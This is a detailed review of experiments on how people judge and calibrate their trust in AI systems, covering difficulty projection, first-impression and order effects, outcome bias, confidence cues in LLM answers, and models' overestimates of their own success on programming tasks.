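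For example, suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. The strong student is six times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem, but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one, so solving a hard problem is much stronger evidence of ability. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to get an easy problem wrong, but only 2.25 times as likely to get a hard one wrong.

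This is a reasonable way to judge students, but it causes problems when people apply human difficulty to an AI system, which is called human projection. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty a person perceives for the AI as λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI), where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. It got about a fifth wrong whether people found the problems easy or hard. Then 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering particular problems correctly, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. The researchers paid participants for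 accurate estimates.

The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which was very close to its actual accuracy. But people overestimated it on the easiest problems, at about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, at about 65%. They also said they were 100% sure in 43% of their estimates for ChatGPT, compared with 14% for humans. Someone who is 100% sure will use a system however serious a mistake would be, and it is hard to see how people could justify such certainty so often about a system that failed a fifth of even the easiest problems.

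In a second stage, participants estimated ChatGPT's chances on a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and estimated again. As the ability model predicts, a success raised their estimate more if the problem they saw was hard for humans, by an extra 1.6 percentage points for every 10 points of difficulty. A failure lowered their estimate less if that problem was hard, but this effect was fairly small, at 0.8 points for every 10. Participants always had to predict one of the hardest problems, so this stage did not test the more worrying inference, that an AI that solves a hard problem can probably solve an easy one.

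It is debatable how much of this is a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux compare their participants with someone who knows that a question's difficulty for humans is irrelevant to how well ChatGPT answers it. Few people knew this in 2023, and before seeing any data, it's natural to expect questions that are harder for people to be harder for AI too. The expectation is also sometimes correct. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well LLMs predict the results of scientific experiments, and their accuracy fell as human-rated difficulty rose. Projection is probably a decent first guess, but it leads to errors if people keep relying on it when a system's results don't fit.

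### How one habit leads to both too much use and too little

Dreyfuss and Raux next ask what happens to people who project difficulty but get plenty of feedback. They model a firm that has two tasks, one easy and one hard by human standards, and can assign each to humans or to an AI. The firm already knows how good its human workers are, but it learns about the AI only from the tasks it assigns to the AI.

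Suppose the AI is better than humans at the hard task and worse at the easy one, so the best policy is to use it only for the hard task. A firm that fully projects cannot settle on this policy. It sees the AI beat humans at the hard task and infers that the AI has more ability than humans, which in the ability model means doing better at everything. So it gives the AI the easy task too. There it sees more failures than it expected, and it estimates the single level of ability that best fits both sets of results. If this level is still above the human level, the firm keeps using the AI for everything. If it is below, the firm stops using the AI altogether and gets no further results that could change its mind.

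The firm therefore uses the AI for everything or for nothing, and either choice can be wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux also consider an AI that gradually improves. The firm starts using it too late, because failures on easy tasks make the AI seem less capable. The same mistaken belief later leads the firm to switch to the AI completely, even for tasks that humans still do better.

To test this, they had participants delegate 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a random human or an AI. After each choice, participants saw whether their pick had solved the problem. Humans solved 78% of the 30 easier problems and 23% of the 30 harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of each set. Participants then made a final choice between humans and the AI for ten problems of each kind.

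Half the participants dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo, whose sample answers appeared letter by letter as if someone were typing. The other half dealt with a "black box" that the instructions described in impersonal language. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the human-like version to encourage more projection. In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group used the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for the harder problems, and 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did so.

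These percentages come from a sample of 117 people, so full adoption was about 20 people against 9. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less full adoption with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the lack of improvement to participants misjudging which problems were harder for humans, and told the second sample that one set was at grade school level and the other at high school level. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for better decisions still comes from the smaller sample.

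The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which could have reduced full adoption without any change in projection. After controlling for these expectations, the effect was about 20 percentage points. In the black box group, participants' beliefs about the AI's performance on the two kinds of problem became uncorrelated by the end, which fits the explanation that they had stopped inferring one from the other.

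The mistake did little harm in this experiment. Using the AI for everything would get 13.2 of the 20 final problems right on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for using only humans. Participants who got a problem wrong also missed only the reward for a right answer. The same choice would do much more harm if α were 99, but we don't know whether people would then be more careful.

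### Odd errors that drive users away

Projection can also discourage people from using a system that works well. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, the economist Emily Oster's website about pregnancy and parenting. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that humans have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, it might explain where in the car to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food.

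Neither answer helps the parent, but the first is a mistake a person might make. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real failures like these. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as more reasonable than the other. Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half the participants saw relatively reasonable useless answers, and the other half saw unreasonable ones.

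Participants who saw unreasonable errors lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the others did, and their ratings of trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable errors, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group (roughly 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (roughly 15) used it in the next three weeks, so the evidence about later use is much weaker.

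Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so many of the people who turned away from it probably underestimated it. But participants who saw reasonable errors kept more of their trust, even though the answers they received were equally useless. In high-stakes work, keeping that trust may be more dangerous than losing it, since a reasonable error is also harder to spot. If the clinician asks about one drug interaction and gets an answer about another drug with a similar name, she may not notice, or she may excuse it as a mistake a colleague would make.

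### Assuming that an AI will choose as people do

People also delegate decisions that have no correct answer, such as how much risk to take with their savings. Overconfidence then means expecting the AI to choose what they would choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment in which 300 people made nine economic choices for small amounts of money, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. Participants were not told that the chatbot was GPT-4o. They earned a bonus for predictions close to its average choice.

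| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. It scored between 0.08 and 0.20 on the scale used by He and colleagues, where 0 means the prediction matched the human average and 1 means it matched GPT-4o's.

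Individual participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who bet ten tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would bet nearly four more. This might be anchoring, because everyone had made their own choices before they made their predictions. To check, He and colleagues asked participants for a prediction about a problem they had not faced themselves, and their choices in similar problems still correlated with their predictions. This makes pure repetition unlikely, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. The new problem was a giving problem with a total of 200 tokens instead of 100 or 300, so participants could have scaled up an earlier number.

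The size of the gap depends on the set-up. The researchers told GPT-4o that it was a "powerful decision-making agent" and had it answer without reasoning first. Other instructions might have produced more human-like choices. Participants read the same instructions, though, so they could have taken them into account.

He and colleagues use a simple model to show how this misperception can make a better AI worse for its users. A user can put effort into studying the problem, act on a default without studying it, or delegate to the AI. Suppose that the default gives her an average loss of 1, and that the AI's choices are off by some amount b, which gives her a loss of b². She thinks they are off by only half as much. If b is 2.1, she expects to lose about 1.10 by delegating, so she doesn't delegate. If developers reduce b to 1.9, she expects to lose about 0.90, so she delegates when studying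 the problem is too much effort. She then loses 3.61, whereas with the worse AI she would have used the default and lost only 1 on average. In Vafa and colleagues' calculus example too, the improvement is large enough to make people use the system but too small to make using it a good idea.

Rambachan and colleagues found that participants with more experience of generative AI did not predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately than those with less, and projected their own choices onto it about as much. This does not support Rambachan's suggestion in MIT's article that people may get better at generalising about LLMs as they use them more. However, the participants never saw how GPT-4o had chosen, and ordinary use of a chatbot may not teach people much about how it would gamble.

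### Newer models and later experiments

The three studies tested models released between 2022 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated them with the models of 2025 or 2026. GPT-3.5's failures on school mathematics are certainly out of date, but there is still a general mismatch between what is easy for people and what is easy for AI. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested leading models on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people solved 96.1% of the problems on average, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Someone who had watched Fable 5 write software might well trust it to count the shapes in a diagram.

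The closest thing to a new test of projection gave a weaker result. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bids measure reliance with real money, since people who expect more successes should bid more.

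If people expect AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do, failures on simple diagrams should lower their bids more. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failures on simple diagrams did significantly reduce how useful people expected AI to be, so such failures may affect what people think of AI more than what they will pay to use it. The results may also differ from Dreyfuss and Raux's because participants saw ten attempts in order of difficulty, with a summary at the end. This would have made it easier to see where the tool failed and to stop relying on a first guess about difficulty.

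Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with an AI whose strengths differ from theirs, as they do with calculators, as long as they can see the pattern. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly argues that a system's benefit depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the areas where it is reliable. The pattern is easy to see across ten diagrams that differ mainly in complexity, but a clinician's questions differ in many ways at once, and she may never see a summary of which answers were wrong.

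Participants bid less when the tool made more errors, but the drop was smaller than one might expect. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure in ten to 21 cents after five. Bids would have fallen from 45 cents to 25 if participants had expected to succeed as often as the tool did in the demonstration and had bid what that chance was worth. They had good reason to expect less success, because they had to write the instructions themselves, but this does not obviously explain why the failure rate made so little difference.

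*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) also found that people revised their beliefs too little. In the study, 240 people used what appeared to be one AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers had scripted its answers, with a different level of accuracy for each task. As participants saw results, they changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, requires.

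Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A participant who finished one task believing that the system was 10 points more accurate started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. This seems to differ from the survey by Vafa and colleagues, where an answer to one question usually had no effect on beliefs about another. But those respondents saw a single answer from an unnamed LLM, while Biswas and colleagues' participants used the same system for many trials, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

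Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, arguing that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task is often better than average at others, and carrying over a third of the difference could be about right. Carrying it over does harm when the tasks are less related than they look. A clinician might raise her estimate of a chatbot's accuracy on drug interactions by 3 or 4 points because it writes good letters. That is a small error by most standards, but if her estimate was 96% and she stops checking answers at 99%, she will start acting on answers that she ought to check.

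## Experiments on first impressions and later errors

If people revise their beliefs too little, as Biswas and colleagues found, the first results they see from an AI system should influence them for a long time. Dietvorst's experiments seem to conflict with this, because people who saw a model make mistakes quickly lost confidence in it. Researchers test how much early results matter by showing people the same results in different orders.

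### Same record, different order

In the standard design, all participants see the same items with the same answers from the system, but one group sees the right answers first and another sees the wrong ones first. As long as the system hasn't changed, the order of the answers isn't evidence of its reliability, so both groups should finish with the same belief about it. Psychologists call it a primacy effect if the early answers count for more, as anchoring predicts, and a recency effect if the late ones do.

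In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) used this design with pictures of insects and spiders. A simulated AI system named the animal in each of 40 pictures, getting 19 right and 21 wrong. Participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 7 after every five pictures. The table shows the share of the system's answers that had been right by the time of each rating.

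| Pictures seen | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 76% | 63% | 54% | 47.5% |
| Wrong answers first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% | 47.5% |

The two rows are equal only at the last point. Before that, the groups have seen different records and should disagree. Even without any bias, the perfect count averages 80% over all eight points in one group and 17% in the other. A difference in average trust during the experiment is therefore poor evidence of anchoring, although researchers often report it as an effect of first impressions. Judgements that people make after the last item are much more informative.

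### Insect experts and novices

Nourani and colleagues analysed 111 participants. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest were mostly computing students who knew little about insects. For each picture, participants saw the system's label and a highlighted area that supposedly explained it. An entomologist on the team had written the labels and marked the areas she would have used herself.

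The order of right and wrong answers made a large difference to the experts' trust. Experts who saw the right answers first began with high trust and lost much of it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the wrong answers first began with low trust and barely raised it, although the system got its last 19 pictures right. An exact running tally of the system's accuracy would have fallen by 52.5 points in the first group and risen by 47.5 in the second, so the system's record alone doesn't explain why trust fell so much more than it rose.

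The experts' written comments afterwards fit these ratings. In the group that saw right answers first, 21 of 28 said their trust had started high and fallen. In the group that saw wrong answers first, only 8 of 27 reported an increase, 11 said they didn't trust the system, and 5 said their trust had gone down. One wrote, "I only became surer that my distrust was the appropriate response." Rabin and Schrag's model describes this kind of interpretation, in which good answers don't count against a bad first impression.

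The best evidence of a primacy effect comes from participants' final accuracy estimates, which were higher among experts who had seen the right answers first than among those who had seen the wrong ones first. If participants had thought the system changed halfway, they would have paid more attention to the recent pictures, which would have produced the opposite result. The evidence on attitudes is weaker, because the effect of order on a final trust questionnaire just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

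Novices trusted the system about equally in both orders and overestimated its accuracy in both. Nourani and colleagues think this is because novices couldn't recognise the errors. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because the novices differed from the experts in other ways. As computing students, they may have thought more highly of image recognition than the experts did. A cleaner test would be to give some novices the right answers and see whether they then behaved like the experts.

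A clinician using a chatbot is probably an expert on some questions and a novice on others. She may permanently stop trusting it after an early mistake about a drug she prescribes every day, but keep trusting it after a similar mistake about a drug she has never used.

### Seeing a system's strengths first

An AI system is usually good at some things and bad at others, so the order in which people encounter its errors depends on what they use it for. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied this with a working tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. They asked students to check whether staff in 30 videos had followed a list of kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it often got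 wrong. The researchers used a ninth rule to check whether participants were paying attention, which left 110 students for the analysis.

Students who started with the tool's weaknesses gave fewer wrong answers about the rules than those who started with its strengths. They also underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and were less confident in these estimates. Both effects were modest, with order accounting for about 6% of the variation in each.

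Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good start led to automation bias. Students who saw the tool's strengths first did report using its explanations more, but their errors could also have another cause. They faced the hard rules last, when they may have been tired or in a hurry. We can't tell from the total number of errors which account is right.

It is also unclear whether a good start made anyone overconfident, in the sense of overestimating the tool's accuracy. The two groups did not differ significantly in their estimates for the things the tool was bad at. If the good start caused the extra errors, it may have done so by making people check less, without changing what they would say about the tool's accuracy, in which case a survey of users' beliefs would miss the problem.

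Half the students saw explanations of the tool's results, which included the relevant parts of each video and the tool's confidence in what it had detected. These explanations did not reduce errors or remove the effect of order. At the end, students predicted whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search. Both groups were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but students who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

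### Repeated sessions

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second chance for a first impression?*, had 201 people complete three sessions, two days apart, because a single session leaves little time to forget or reconsider a first impression. In each session, participants searched twice for the only one of twelve houses that met several requirements, with a small bonus for finding it. They could ask an AI system for a suggestion and check it by opening the house's details. The system was either right in both searches of a session or wrong in both. Eight groups covered all the possible sequences across the three sessions, such as right–wrong–wrong.

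Tolmeijer and colleagues measured trust after each session and compared the averages over all three. When the system was right in only one session, average trust was higher if that session came first than if it came last. When it was right in two sessions, the order made no significant difference. They also found no significant difference between the group whose system was right only in the first session and the group whose system was wrong only in the first session. They took this as further evidence that first impressions matter, since the second group had received more good advice.

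This comparison has the same problem as the average ratings of the insect system. If a user's trust perfectly matched the system's running accuracy, it would average 61% over the three sessions when the system was right, wrong, wrong, and 39% when it was wrong, right, right. So an unbiased user could trust the worse system more on average, just because its early success raised its running accuracy in all three sessions.

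How often people acted on wrong advice is more revealing. Tolmeijer and colleagues report the share of each group that asked for a suggestion and the share of those people who submitted it. The rates below are calculated from these figures.

| Wrong advice in | Earlier sessions | Share of wrong suggestions that people submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Session 2 | Right | 36% (27 of 75) |
| Session 2 | Wrong | 8% (4 of 52) |
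| Session 3 | Right, right | 11% (4 of 37) |
| Session 3 | All other sequences | 10% (8 of 77) |

In the second session, people were more than four times as likely to submit a wrong suggestion if the system had been right two days earlier. They relied on it too much after only two pieces of good advice. Two good answers are some evidence that a system works, so relying on it more was not unreasonable in itself, but submitting its suggestion without opening the details was a mistake.

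By the third session the difference had disappeared, even for people who had received only good advice until then. Participants may have become better at the task, since they found the right house 66% of the time in the second session and 92% in the third. The samples are small and most people are counted twice, so the third-session result might also be due to chance. Still, the results don't support the idea that overreliance simply builds up with every success.

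Trust also recovered in the wrong–right–right group, rising from the first session to the second and again to the third. Tolmeijer and colleagues had expected the bad start to prevent this, and suggest that people may have thought the system was learning. The insect experts were much less forgiving, perhaps because they saw 21 errors before the system got anything right and had no two-day breaks.

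### Why one failure outweighs one success

Other researchers measure how much each result changes a person's trust. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Trust in an automatic pump rose slowly while it worked, then dropped sharply after a fault on trial 26 and again after one on trial 40. With so few faults, it is hard to know whether people reacted to the failures themselves or to the surprise.

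Yang and colleagues tested an automated aid that failed more often. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they made an initial choice, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, so it failed 12, 8 or 4 times.

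| Own choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

For people who were right throughout, one failure by the aid cancelled about three successes. A rational person who expected successes would also react more strongly to failures, so this need not be a bias against machines that make mistakes, though Yang and colleagues mention the name "negativity bias" for it. For example, by Laplace's rule, someone who has seen 8 successes in 10 trials puts the chance of another at 75%. One more success raises this to 77%, and a failure lowers it to 69%, which is exactly three times as far.

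A failure should move a well-calibrated belief p/(1 − p) times as far as a success, where p is the expected chance of success. Otherwise the person could predict which way their own belief would move on average. The ratio is 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. A trust rating isn't a probability, so the comparison is rough, but a ratio of 3 doesn't look excessive for an aid that is right 70% to 90% of the time.

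Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, which is one sign that people were not such careful learners. If they were, the ratio should be much larger for the group whose aid was right 90% of the time than for the group whose aid was right 70% of the time. But with 75 people split into three groups, the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

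### Errors that do no harm

The last three rows of the table are all failures by the aid, but they did not reduce trust equally. People lowered their trust by 5.0 points when they had the right answer and changed it on the aid's advice, but by only 3.7 when they kept it. The aid was equally wrong in both cases, but the people who overruled it avoided the consequences. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out.

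Yang and colleagues did not control whether people followed the aid, so some of the difference may have another cause. People were probably more likely to follow a wrong recommendation when they already trusted the aid more, so they had more trust to lose. A stronger test would hold the person's final answer constant and vary only the result.

Outcome bias would be a problem wherever someone else catches the errors. If a chatbot misses a drug interaction and the pharmacist catches it, the patient is unharmed and the clinician may hardly change her view of the chatbot. She should change it just as much as if the patient had been injured, because the pharmacist may not catch the next error. This is an extrapolation from a picture-memory game in which an error cost at most a little money, and Yang and colleagues call for follow-up work on harder tasks such as medical decisions.

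### What people do when they learn the outcome

In all the experiments described so far, participants could discover errors if they knew enough or checked. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) varied whether participants could. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants predicted how likely couples who met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw an AI's predictions for the same couples and could revise their own. Some participants learned after each revision whether the couple had wanted a second date, and others never did.

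People who learned the outcomes relied on the AI more, with a weight of advice about 0.3 standard deviations higher in both experiments. This makes sense because the outcomes showed them that the AI predicted better than they did on average. Explanations of the AI's predictions had no reliable effect. Ahn and colleagues mention a study by Kahr et al. in which human-like explanations had no effect on trust by themselves but increased trust in a highly accurate model.

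Ahn and colleagues then looked at how reliance changed from one couple to the next. When people had moved towards the AI's prediction and then learned that their first guess had been better, they relied on the AI less for the next couple. People who didn't learn the outcomes showed no such drop. So feedback raised reliance overall but lowered it after advice that had made a guess worse. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the comparison with people who had no feedback makes it fairly convincing.

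It is less clear that people were right to react this way. Suppose the AI gives a couple a 30% chance of wanting to meet again, the participant says 50%, and the couple do want to. The AI looks worse than the participant, but if its probabilities are well calibrated, this should happen with three in ten such couples, so a participant who stops using the AI after one of them is reacting to bad luck. Participants also made larger errors on the next couple after receiving harmful advice.

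Feedback made extreme reactions more common. The share of revisions that went beyond the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. This may be why feedback reduced errors only slightly in one experiment and had no significant effect in the other.

### When a good impression survives

A single failure can undo the trust a system gained from three successes, yet novices kept trusting a system that was wrong more than half the time. These results are compatible if trust depends on how many failures people notice. Yang and colleagues found that trust rose by 1.2 points after an apparent success and fell by 3.7 after an apparent failure. As a rough estimate, trust would keep rising at those rates as long as people noticed failures on fewer than about a quarter of trials (1.2/4.9). Someone who notices every error would gradually lose trust in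 a system that is wrong 30% of the time, while someone who notices half of them would gain trust in any system that is wrong less than about 49% of the time.

The insect classifier was wrong 52.5% of the time, so by this arithmetic, novices would have gained trust if they noticed fewer than 47% of its errors. The exact figures are unreliable, because they come from a different task and trust can't rise indefinitely. But they show that reacting strongly to failures does little to protect people who miss many of them or whose system rarely fails. At an error rate of 1%, even a user who notices every error gets 99 small increases in trust for each large drop.

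People can sometimes notice that something is wrong without feedback. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, nobody told participants whether the advice had been right, but 39 of the 46 mostly stuck to their own judgement with the model that diagnosed dengue too often. Only 7 did so with the balanced model, whose errors were just as frequent but scattered. Participants seem to have judged the models by whether the errors formed a suspicious pattern.

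Nourani and colleagues assigned the order of errors at random, so we can be fairly confident that early errors lowered the experts' final estimates. Ahn and colleagues randomised feedback, which supports the claim that people must learn about a harmful error before it changes their reliance. The claims that novices missed the errors and that people partly forgive harmless errors have weaker support, because they depend on non-randomised comparisons between people or situations.

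None of these experiments tested the case that matters most for high-stakes work, a system that is right 99% of the time and then fails late and badly. Conclusions about that case are still inferences. Yang and colleagues' best aid was right 90% of the time, and Tolmeijer and colleagues' system was wrong for whole sessions. A long run of good results can also lead people to stop checking. They are then less likely to notice the next error, and if they miss it, they count it as another correct answer.

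None of the systems was an LLM either. An insect expert can see at a glance that a label is wrong, and a house hunter can open the listing. The clinician may have no such way to check a chatbot's answer about two drugs. She would then be in the same position as the novices for most of the questions she has reason to ask.

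## Experiments on how a single answer is judged

A clinician who can't check a chatbot's answer can still judge it by cues such as its length and how confident it sounds. These cues help only if they differ between right and wrong answers. The answer may also influence her own judgement, even if she doesn't fully accept it.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An LLM chooses its words by giving each possible next word a probability. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probability it gave each option. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) treated the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence and compared it with people's confidence in the same answer. Users normally see only the text, so they have to guess how confident the model is.

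The researchers gave 350 exam questions each to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, and 336 trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Then 122 people each read 40 of these questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

People's confidence matched the models' accuracy less well than the models' own confidence did. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. With GPT-3.5, people's confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average. On the exam questions, the error was mainly overconfidence.

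The size of this error depends on the choice of questions. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, partly because the researchers wanted questions spread evenly from low to high model confidence. A random sample would probably have been easier. Someone who correctly believed that GPT-3.5 gets most exam questions right would have looked overconfident here, so people may overestimate LLMs by less in everyday use.

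People were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, a difference called the discrimination gap. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 78% for GPT-4o. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice of questions is a less likely explanation for this gap, because the people and the models judged the same answers. People who thought they knew a subject well were not significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

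For high-stakes work, the discrimination gap is arguably the bigger problem. A clinician who overestimates a chatbot by the same amount on every question could correct this by lowering all her estimates. But if she can't tell good answers from bad ones, her only safe options are to check all of them or to stop using the chatbot.

### Longer explanations and hedged wording

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues paired each answer with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. The LLM also wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of the answer.

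People were more confident when explanations were longer, but long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was higher for the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, which is not a reliable difference. Length may be a fair cue when a person writes the explanation, since someone who knows little about a subject usually has little to say about it, but an LLM can write a hundred words in support of any answer.

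People's confidence in the LLM's answers depended strongly on the wording. It was lowest when the wording expressed uncertainty and highest when it expressed certainty. The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence, so people were responding to wording that gave no information about whether the answer was right. This suggests that they would also respond to informative wording.

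To estimate how much informative wording would help, Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed their data using only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. This is a simulation, though, and nobody in the experiment used a system that consistently hedged when it was unsure. Users of such a system might pay more attention to the hedges after learning that they were informative, or might ignore them if they appeared too often.

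Informative wording did not lead people to better answers. On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the LLM's. They agreed with the LLM 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the LLM was right 39% of the time. Keeping only the judgements with matching wording did not improve their accuracy, presumably because they knew too little to find the right answer even when they doubted the LLM's.

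The clinician would benefit more from a warning, because she can look up the answer. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and the chatbot hedges on 20, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. She checks those 20 and acts on the other 80, of which 78 (97.5%) are right. This is accurate enough if the cost ratio α is 19, where the deployment threshold is 95%, but not if α is 99. These hedges would separate right from wrong answers slightly better than the models' own confidence did in the experiment. Good wording can therefore save a lot of checking on moderately risky questions, but the most dangerous ones would still need to be checked.

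### How confident an AI seems

People also infer an adviser's confidence when the adviser doesn't state it. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied this in seven experiments with about 500 people in total. In the basic version, participants decided which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another person or a robot do the same task, and rated how confident the person or robot seemed in each choice.

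The ratings depended on how hard the choice was, whether it was correct and how long it took. These are sensible cues, because people's response times reveal something about their confidence. But participants also rated the robot as more confident than the person, although the same formulas generated the behaviour of both.

In two of the experiments, both the person and the AI appeared to take about a quarter of a second over every choice, however difficult. Participants still thought the AI was more confident than the person. They also thought so when the researchers called the AI a "computer algorithm" and when the task was a general knowledge quiz. The difference was smaller when the task was recognising emotions.

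The final experiment manipulated what participants believed about the accuracy of the person and the AI, and showed that these beliefs help cause the difference. In an interview reported in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, Colombatto said that people usually convey how confident they are when they give advice, and that AI lacks these cues. Observers may therefore judge an AI's confidence from what they already believe about the system.

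This could lead to double counting. Suppose the clinician thinks chatbots are good at medicine, so a plain answer about two drugs seems confident to her. If she then treats this confidence as further evidence that the answer is right, she has used her original belief twice. Colombatto and Fleming's results don't show this directly, because participants rated how sure the AI seemed, and an observer can think an adviser is both sure and wrong.

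### Asking the system how sure it is

An obvious check is to ask the LLM how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Anthropic's more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the OpenAI and Meta models showed no such trend.

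In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine tasks. The model could decline a task, or attempt it and gain a dollar for success or lose a dollar for failure. This makes the deployment threshold 50%. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, which means attempting every task would earn nothing on average.

The models' choices made sense given their estimates of their own success, but these estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many tasks. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates as the failures accumulated, and its profits stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but this was enough for it to start declining about half the tasks and make a profit. After repeated failures, every model still predicted it would succeed on more than half of the tasks.

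Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models working as AI agents on 499 longer programming tasks, asking them after every step to estimate their chance of success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they completed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering gave no better estimates than those that didn't.

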